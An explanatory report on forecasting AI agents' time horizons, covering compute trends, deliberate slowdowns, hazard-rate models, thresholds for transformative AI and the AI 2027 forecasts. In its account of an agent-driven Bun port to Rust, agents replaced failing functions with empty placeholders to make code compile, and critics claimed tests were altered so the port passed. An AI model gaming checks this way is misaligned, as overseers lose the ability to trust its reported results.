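Other explanations rely on neither faster spending nor AI researchers. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same a year later. On this reading, Anthropic sped up later simply because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

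OpenAI's pre-training data show that compute turns into progress unevenly. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing its pre-training problems, applying two years of stored-up research and using compute it already had. If so, part of the recent progress reflects earlier investment and will not repeat at the same pace. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

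The effect of a compute slowdown depends on what caused the acceleration in time horizons. If rising spending drove it, the acceleration will fade when spending levels off. If AI research labour drove it, horizons could keep growing quickly for a while even as compute grows more slowly.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) multiplies the strengths of the links in the feedback loop and concludes from this rough calculation that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. This supports Whitfill and colleagues' assumption for now, but not necessarily for 2028.

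The loop could also weaken if compute stops growing, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers who couldn't scale up would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks the effect on a software-only loop is probably small, because companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

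### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments could also slow progress on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

A pause of a few weeks at one company would delay a forecast by a few weeks at most. A coordinated slowdown could delay the forecasts more than a shortage of money, because it could start sooner. If an agreement slowed the doubling of time horizons from every four months to every eight, starting in January 2027, the forecast for work-month tasks would move from May to September 2027 and the forecast for work-year tasks from July 2028 to early 2030. A slowdown in compute that starts in 2028 would not change the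 work-month date.

The effect also depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on training compute would still let companies improve their algorithms. OpenAI has proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure for pacing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes for common limits based on it. But log-perplexity covers only pre-training, and thezvi notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because they depend on each company's tokenizer and training data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how it allocates compute, among other things, and expects its figures to change if companies coordinate.

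Forecasters can't estimate the chance of a coordinated slowdown from METR's chart, because its data include none. Many therefore state their dates conditionally. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", as thezvi reports, and the group calls for such a slowdown in the same post.

Assuming no deliberate slowdown can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down deliberately. If the forecaster also thinks a substantial slowdown is 30% likely and would cut that chance to 10%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Dropping the assumption therefore moves the median date past the end of 2027.

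## Does a month-long human task require an agent that stays coherent for a month?

Agents can complete many month-long human tasks without any single agent staying coherent for a month, provided that someone can split the work into pieces and check each one. In May 2026, agents supervised by one engineer translated a program of more than 500,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Other month-long work can't be split this way, and METR's data can't yet show how an agent's chance of failure changes as it works on a single long task.

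### Human time, running time and the longest coherent stretch

A month-long task takes a person 167 hours, but an agent may run for much less time. A task's longest coherent stretch is the largest part that one worker has to keep consistent in their head, because later decisions depend on earlier ones that aren't written down. Forty unrelated bug fixes could take a person a month, but their longest coherent stretch might be an afternoon.

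As the first section explained, running time is weak evidence of ability. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for 12 times as long and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for only 1.9 times as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that they reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep.

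Because METR leaves out jobs that people could split into independent pieces, its long tasks should require long stretches of coherent work. Most real projects can be split this way only partly.

### The Bun port

Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in releasing it kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

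In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Bun's code to Rust in 11 days. He used about 50 workflows, or loops in which agents write, review and correct code. The workflows ran mostly in phases, with up to 64 agents at once. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he has a stake in the result.

He estimates that the port would have taken a small team a year. For three engineers, that is 6,000 hours, or 36 work-months. It could have taken longer, because people often underestimate rewrites. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old version that the new one then has to copy. This port took eleven days, which left little time for new features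 to accumulate.

Each coherent stretch of work was much shorter than 36 work-months. The old code had 1,448 files, averaging 370 lines each. If the whole port would take people 6,000 hours, each file would take them about four hours, including its share of the debugging. That is well within the 16-hour horizon that METR measured for the best model that spring.

### What made the port divisible

Bun's old Zig code already settled most of the design questions that make a project hard to split. Each new file had to do what the old one did, so an agent could translate it without knowing much about the others. Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*, a Czech news report, says that the 780,000 lines of Rust deliberately resemble the Zig code, which makes the port easier to check.

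Sumner put the remaining shared decisions into two files that every agent could work from. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. A separate workflow then determined how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table.

The agents' mistakes were also easy to find. None of their first draft worked, but the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow could divide among 64 agents. Bun's tests, which make about a million checks, are in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and the new version. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for bugs without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

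Sumner had to deal with problems that affected the whole project. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began interfering with each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders until he gave the reviewers a new rule. The new code also had circular dependencies, which took two more workflows to fix. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the workflows, so one person, who had worked on Bun for five years, followed the project from beginning to end.

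### After the tests passed

Sumner merged the port into Bun's main version on 14 May. He says Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports this. According to Bun (2026), the first general release with the Rust code came on 20 August.

In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the developer Tom Lockwood (2026) counted the proposed changes from the project's bot that were still awaiting a decision. There were 1,277 on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. He estimated that running the automatic checks on all of them, one after another, would take 86 days. Some had nothing to do with the port, but agents were proposing changes faster than the project was dealing with them.

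Lockwood also doubted that the reported $165,000 for use of the model covered the whole job. He roughly guessed that the total was close to $800,000, assuming the work kept costing $10,000 a day. That is more than the $600,000 that 6,000 hours of skilled work would cost at $100 an hour, so the agents may not have saved money, though they certainly saved time.

People also disputed how much the tests proved. Techzine's Dutch news report *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* says critics claimed that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting bugs the Zig version didn't have. *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, asked why tests that supposedly made a million unreviewed lines safe hadn't caught the old version's bugs. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler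 catches many memory errors that tests miss. But it doesn't fully check code marked "unsafe", and Sumner plans to reduce such code only gradually.

### The arithmetic of dividing a month

Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon, and someone splits a work-month into ten 16-hour pieces. The agent completes each piece half the time. If nobody checks the pieces and the project needs all ten, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

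Now suppose a check catches every failure and the agent gets up to seven attempts at each piece. The agent fails all seven attempts at a given piece only 0.8% of the time, so it completes all ten pieces about 92% of the time. It needs about two attempts per piece on average, which only doubles the total work.

Most checks miss some failures. The table shows how this changes the result, and compares ten long pieces with 160 one-hour pieces. The same agent completes each one-hour piece 92% of the time.

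| Share of failures the check catches | Ten 16-hour pieces, up to 7 attempts each | 160 one-hour pieces, up to 3 attempts each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 21% |
| 99% | 84% | 79% |
| 100% | 92% | 91% |

With a perfect check, the agent does about 175 hours' worth of work in total using smaller pieces, compared with about 320 using long ones. But smaller pieces don't make up for a poor check, because each extra piece is another chance for a mistake to go unnoticed. If the check misses one failure in ten, the project's chance of success falls below 40% with either size of piece.

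Several reviewers can make a check stricter. If each catches 70% of failures and their misses are independent, two reviewers catch 91%. Reviewers that run on the same model, as in the Bun port, probably miss many of the same bugs, so the second one adds less.

The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. METR's results suggest otherwise, because GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If an agent can never do a third of the pieces, there is only a 1.7% chance that it can do all ten, and retrying doesn't help. Someone would have to split the failed pieces differently, give them to another model or do them by hand. A perfect check is still useful because it shows which pieces those are.

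### Month-long work that doesn't divide

Designing Bun was harder to divide than porting it. For example, the decision to combine JavaScript's automatic memory management with Zig's manual kind affected much of the program, and Sumner blames the combination for many of the later crashes and leaks. No test could have checked that decision in the first month. Other kinds of month-long work have similar problems:

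- In a research project, each experiment depends on what the previous one showed. If the researcher misreads a result in the first week, the next three weeks may be wasted without any test failing.
- An engineer may have to find a fault that appears in a live service about once a week. A month gives only four chances to observe it, and running more agents doesn't make it appear more often.
- A consultant may have to find out what a client wants while the client is still deciding. A bad meeting changes what the client thinks, so the consultant can't simply try it again.

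Even when work has to happen in order, one agent can hand it to the next if it leaves good notes. But it is hard to know what to write down, because an odd reading from the first week that nobody thought was important might later explain a fault that recurs every week.

### Does an agent become more or less reliable as it works?

If one agent has to do the whole task, its chances depend on its hazard rate, the chance per unit of task length that it makes an error it doesn't recover from. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent's hazard rate is constant and found that this fitted METR's 2025 data well. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

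S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so the horizon works like a half-life. However much of a task the agent has already completed, it has a 50% chance of getting through the next h hours' worth. Ord gives one reason to expect this in Forethought's edition of the essay: a task is a series of steps, and the attempt could end at any of them.

If an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours has a constant hazard, its chance of success halves with every 16 hours of task length. A work-month contains more than ten such periods, so the agent would complete a month-long task less than 0.1% of the time. A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times shorter. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

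In early 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, which studies how long patients or machines last. The curve adds one number, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. In the second case, an agent that has got through the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next few. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

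The table compares the two formulas with METR's own curve, using a β of 0.86 as before, for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 31% |
| 167 hours | 0.07% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of 40 hours, has a 6% chance of completing a month-long task with a constant hazard, 20% with a falling hazard and 23% on METR's curve. The choice of curve doesn't change the dates when the 50% horizon reaches a month, because all three curves give a 50% chance once the horizon is 167 hours.

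Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted Hamilton's result in February 2026 and gave up the constant rate. He was persuaded because k was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. k also hardly changed as models improved, which suggests that newer models fail less often throughout a task, but that their failure rate falls no more steeply as the task goes on. At a 16-hour horizon, the human k of 0.37 would give a 19% chance of success on a month-long task, three times the figure for a k of 0.6. The human estimate is uncertain, though, because METR has only a few human attempts per task. David Rein told AXRP that METR would need more people to attempt each task before it could make good use of their failures.

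### Why the curves can't answer the question

The fitted curves compare different tasks, which differ in more than length. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 64 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and four hours on the rest. It completes 45% of 16-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, 45% at 16 hours would mean only 20% at 32, so a fitted curve would suggest that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. In fact, its hazard on each task stays the same, and almost all its successes at 32 hours are on tasks that suit it.

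Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any METR curve with a β of 1 or less, and so can tasks whose hazards rise as the agent works. Hamilton's k below 1 therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, and more one-off results wouldn't show it either.

Running the same task more than once can help. With a constant hazard, two runs of a 16-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a 32-hour task, which is 36% of the time in the example above. If the hazard rises during a task, both 16-hour runs succeed more often than one 32-hour run because they avoid the riskier later hours. If the hazard falls, both succeed less often than the single long run.

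Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the results suggested a rising hazard, as would happen if mistakes accumulated. The evidence was weaker on the enlarged suite. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

The test also relies on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a 16-hour task is like the first 16 hours of a longer one. The results would look the same if long tasks were instead harder for AI than their human times suggest. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping agents at different points and scoring their work so far.

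Whether to divide work among fresh agents also depends on how the hazard changes over a run. If it rises, using a fresh agent for each piece avoids the risky later hours. If it falls, each fresh agent repeats the risky early hours, so letting one agent continue would be better.

### Learning on the job

People get better at a job while they do it. METR's outside contractors took far longer than the maintainers of the same codebase, and much of that gap must come from what the maintainers had learned. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of learning is the main thing AI models lack. In his view, employees are valuable mostly because they build up context, learn from failures and make small improvements as they practise, and a model can't do this because it starts each session from the same point.

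Patel compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes were. If month-long work is like learning the saxophone, an agent could do each week's work competently and still fail, because it wouldn't improve from one week to the next.

The usual reply is that agents can keep what they learn outside the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They can read long transcripts of their earlier work, save facts with memory tools and write notes for later sessions. The Bun port supports this for software. Agents that knew nothing of Sumner's three-hour discussion followed its conclusions from a file. When he corrected a mistake in a workflow's instructions, every agent that ran afterwards had the correction, whereas each member of a human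 team would have had to learn it.

A long transcript alone can't keep an agent coherent for a month. By the earlier estimate, a month-long task would take about 111 million tokens. A model that can read a million tokens at once would see less than 1% of that, so it would have to summarise its work about 110 times. If each summary had a 1% chance of losing a particular fact, a fact from the first day would survive to the end only about a third of the time. Saving the fact to a file avoids the loss, but only if the agent realises early that it matters.

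Sumner did much of this noticing in the Bun port. He spotted the placeholder functions and wrote the rule against them. He had also learned years earlier, from porting another program to a different language, that porting everything at once works better than porting in stages. The Bun port is therefore good evidence that agents can use written lessons, but much weaker evidence that they can work out which lessons to write.

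Notes also work better for some jobs than for others. Most of what a programmer needs to know about a codebase is in the code, the tests and the discussions around them, where an agent can read it. A manager's knowledge of which colleague will object to a plan, or an editor's sense of what a writer is trying to say, is harder to write down. METR's tasks are more like the programmer's work, and its human completion times come from people who are new to the project. Agents could therefore reach a month-long horizon on METR's tasks well before they could replace someone who has been in a job for a year.

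## Which horizon, at which reliability, would mark transformative AI?

No particular horizon marks transformative AI, so forecasters have to choose one. Published choices range from one work-month at 50% success to ten work-years at 80%. These two thresholds are about nine doublings apart, or three years of progress at four months per doubling. Most published choices are thresholds for automating software work, and predicting a transformed economy from them requires further assumptions about AI research and other kinds of jobs.

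### Why the definition gives no number

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, whereas a time horizon measures success on test tasks, nearly all of them technical. To connect the two, a forecaster has to estimate three things that METR's chart does not show: how long a test task must be before an AI that completes it could also do real jobs, how much of the economy those jobs make up, and how quickly employers would hand them over.

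Human abilities don't provide a natural threshold either. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* considers setting the threshold at a human lifespan of about 80 years, or at infinity, and finds neither principled. Someone who spends twenty years building a company uses many skills, such as programming, raising money and hiring, rather than a single twenty-year skill, and learns others as needed. A principled forecast would identify all these skills and the horizon at which an AI has mastered them, but nobody knows how to do that.

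### METR's choice of a month

Kwa and colleagues chose one work-month at 50% success for two reasons. One comes from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares AI with experts who have limited time. He defines a "t-AGI" as a system that does better at most kinds of mental work than most experts who have time t. A one-month AGI would be better at founding a startup, writing a new operating system or making scientific discoveries than experts who have a month.

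METR took its one-month threshold from Ngo but measures something different. An agent reaches METR's one-month horizon when it completes half of a set of mostly software tasks of that length, regardless of how well experts would do on them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are not forecasting one-month AGI. They think an AI with a one-month software horizon might still be capable in many other areas, because AI's abilities in different areas have tended to improve together. Ngo's framework also supports a longer threshold, since he expects AI to beat people at "basically everything" only when it reaches one-year AGI.

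The other reason is that new employees start to be useful after about a month. An AI that could learn how a company works, as they do, could take on work that depends on inside knowledge. But according to the source that Kwa and colleagues cite, onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year, so this reason fits a wide range of thresholds. METR's tasks are also self-contained and don't test whether an agent can learn how a company works. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that they can't rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon would be transformative, even at 50% reliability.

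Month-long tasks may also differ too much for one number to describe them all. A commenter on Ngo's post had spent a month or two working out how best to think about a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The commenter thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, also a month's work for a person, but language models would never do research like the lidar project without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people might otherwise think.

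### Thresholds for automating coding

In their forecast for *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic both used an 80% success rate to set the threshold for a superhuman coder, which the AI Futures Project considers a higher bar than METR's. They thought an AI with skills as even as an engineer's would need somewhat less than 50%, partly because METR's human times leave out everyone who failed. Current AI is much less even, doing very well on some tasks and badly on others, so it might need more than 90%. They expected a superhuman coder to be more even than today's models and chose 80%, a rate for which METR also publishes figures.

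Jurkovic's median was one and a half work-months, with an 80% interval of 16 to 4,000 hours. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. He also noted that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when their failures were counted, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks quite early. GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon at 80% reliability is eight hours, one doubling below the lower end of his interval.

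Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, and almost certainly more than a week. He then raised this to ten years on METR's scale, mainly because the test tasks come with better feedback than real projects, and because METR's workers were competent but not the best and didn't know the code. His 80% interval on METR's scale runs from one month to 1,200 years. The upper end is so high because METR's tasks might be such a poor guide to real work that an AI would need an extremely long horizon on them to handle a few months of work on the job.

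Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This is a reasonable way to revise a threshold, since watching agents work is the best way to learn how useful a given horizon is. But it makes the threshold depend on one person's impression of the latest model.

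### What the choice is worth in months

The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's horizons in spring 2026, which were 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. It assumes that both double every four months.

| Length of task | Doublings at 50% success | Months | Doublings at 80% success | Months | Who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One work-month | 3.4 | 14 | 5.8 | 23 | Kwa and colleagues, at 50% |
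| One and a half work-months | 4.0 | 16 | 6.3 | 25 | Jurkovic, at 80% |
| One work-year | 7.0 | 28 | 9.3 | 37 | Kokotajlo from April 2026, at 80% |
| Three work-years | 8.6 | 34 | 10.9 | 44 | Kokotajlo before April 2026, at 80% |
| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 41 | 12.7 | 51 | Lifland in 2025, at 80% |

Requiring 80% success adds 2.4 doublings, or about nine and a half months, to every row. Kokotajlo's revised threshold comes a little over six months sooner than his original one. Moving from METR's threshold to Lifland's adds 37 months, and would add more than five years if horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon would take about five months off the 50% figures but wouldn't change the gaps between rows, which would shrink only if horizons doubled faster.

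### When 80% isn't enough

Marcus calls 50% reliability a low bar and notes that there is no data at 95% or 99%. A reader of his article replied that the right bar depends on who sees the output. Developers who check everything can keep the successes and discard the rest, so 50% is very useful to them. If the output goes straight to a customer, the reader thinks an agent needs to succeed 95% to 99.9% of the time.

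A calculation with invented prices shows why. Suppose a person charges $1,600 for a 16-hour job and an agent attempts it for $100. If a $200 check catches every failure, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so the job costs $600 and the agent is worth using. If the check costs $1,200 because the reviewer has to redo most of the work, the two attempts cost $2,600 and the person is cheaper. Now suppose nobody can check the work and a hidden mistake costs $100,000. The agent saves money only if it fails less than 1.5% of the time, assuming the person never makes that mistake. METR (2026) similarly notes that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

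On METR's curve with a β of 0.86, the 98% horizon is about 92 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 98% horizon of one work-month would be almost ten doublings away, or 40 months. These figures are rough because METR can't measure horizons at such high success rates. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

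The case for a high threshold is therefore strong for work where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. It is weaker for software, where tests find many mistakes before anyone uses the program. Even there, METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

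### Might no finite horizon be enough?

The AI Futures Project uses horizons itself, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

The lack of a maximum length for software projects isn't a very serious worry, because no programmer works on an indivisible task for decades, and Ngo argues that people can almost always split projects longer than a year into parts. A more serious worry is that METR's tasks may leave out abilities that the job requires. If so, an AI could have a horizon of centuries on fully specified, automatically scored tasks and still be unable to work out what a client wants. Redwood Research observes that on many tasks without easy checks, agents have poor judgement and struggle to recognise their own mistakes.

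METR's task suite also can't show what a very long horizon would mean. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the project alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve interacting with a person.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to set the threshold by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is an uplift of 20, while the project's full model gives 32. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, and on that scale 32 is only 0.7 doublings above 20. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, that gap would take three and a half months to close.

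This approach makes the threshold much less uncertain but the starting point more uncertain. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, with a rough lower bound of 1.04, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Uplifts of 1.04 and 4 imply gains of 0.04 and 3, which are more than six doublings, or 31 months, apart. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead defines the milestone as a share of work.

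### Comparing AI with people at every length

Another proposal keeps the horizon but drops the fixed success rate. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so it may be unreasonable to require a 50% success rate from AI on tasks where people's rate is far lower. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, uses METR's records of people's failed attempts to estimate how their success rate falls with task length. On this curve, people have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and succeed on about 22% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of month-long tasks. The post appears to count a month as about 730 hours. For a work-month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%.

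The human-relative horizon is the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than people, which is where the two curves cross. If h and β describe the AI's curve, as before, and hₚ and βₚ describe people's, the curves cross at a task length t given by

ln t = (β ln h − βₚ ln hₚ) / (β − βₚ)

GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its success rate starts higher than people's but falls more steeply, and the curves cross at about four and a half hours. As an AI's slope β falls towards people's slope βₚ, the crossing point moves towards infinity. Once the slopes are equal, an AI that is better on short tasks is better at every length. "Human level" then has a definite meaning, and an AI can reach it with a finite 50% horizon.

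The results depend heavily on how well the human workers did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because its curve is almost exactly as steep as people's. If people instead succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes. The post warns against reading much into the 444 billion figure, but it estimates that stronger human results would delay by only a few months the date when AI passes people at every task length.

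Compared with METR's workers, AI had effectively reached human level on this measure by late 2025, but the economy wasn't transformed. The most likely explanation is that the workers' success rates understate what people can do. METR thinks they lacked good incentives to finish long tasks, and the AI Futures Project suspects that many didn't want to spend months on artificial work for limited pay. The proposal defines human level better than a fixed percentage does, but using it requires success rates from well-paid, motivated people on long tasks. METR would have to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

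### From software to the wider economy

Automating software work wouldn't by itself transform the economy. If programming accounted for, say, 3% of an economy's spending, making it free would save about 3%, far less than the Industrial Revolution's effect. To have a comparable effect, AI would have to become as capable at other jobs, or automated programmers would have to help build AI that is.

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on automated programmers as its milestone. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes separate steps in *AI 2027* for automating coding, automating all AI research, reaching superintelligence and expanding physical industry with robots. A horizon threshold gives a date only for the automation of coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues also forecast a milestone closer to transformative AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

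A software horizon gives some evidence about AI's ability to do AI research, because much of that research is programming. But it is difficult to convert a horizon into an estimate of how much AI would speed up research. METR explains that this would require measuring how long researchers spend instructing agents, waiting for them, checking their work and writing code themselves, for tasks of different lengths. Researchers also choose which experiments to run, a skill that METR's tasks hardly test.

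Software horizons are an even weaker guide to the rest of the economy. METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, the screen-based tasks would reach the same threshold 21 to 27 months later. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours required. A threshold stated in hours would mean little for work like that.

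## How have published AGI scenarios used the horizon trend?

The AI Futures Project has made the fullest published use of the horizon trend. In 2025 it extended the trend to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers, and it relied heavily on METR's chart until spring 2026. By November 2026 its forecasts hardly used the chart. That month, all its forecasters expected AI to replace a company's researchers as well during 2027, and they based that date mainly on METR's report on Anthropic.

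The table covers two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. A superhuman coder and an Automated Coder (AC) both replace a company's programmers, but a superhuman coder must also be much faster and cheaper than the programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) replaces the researchers too, and a company would rather have only the SAR than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

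| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Role of horizons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | about 2027 | 2030 | One of two methods, and part of the other |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 | Set the level of ability required |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Set the level of ability required |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | One of three ways to set that level |
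| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | No direct role |

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Its agents are unreliable in 2025, and by March 2027 it has a superhuman coder. According to co-author Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI then passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The story then splits into an ending in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

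The AI 2027 scenario was not based on the horizon trend. One of its authors later wrote that it was almost finished before METR published its chart in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic used the trend in the accompanying forecast to estimate when a superhuman coder might arrive. They defined that milestone as the point when a company with 100 research engineers could run 3,000 agents on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer takes.

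Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon method extends METR's trend to a chosen threshold. Their other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with a continuous score. People who spent eight hours on a task had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. They fitted an S-curve to the record scores and projected that AI would reach 1.5, roughly what the best people score, in 2026.

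An AI with that score would still lack much of what a superhuman coder needs. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch did the same.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
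| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

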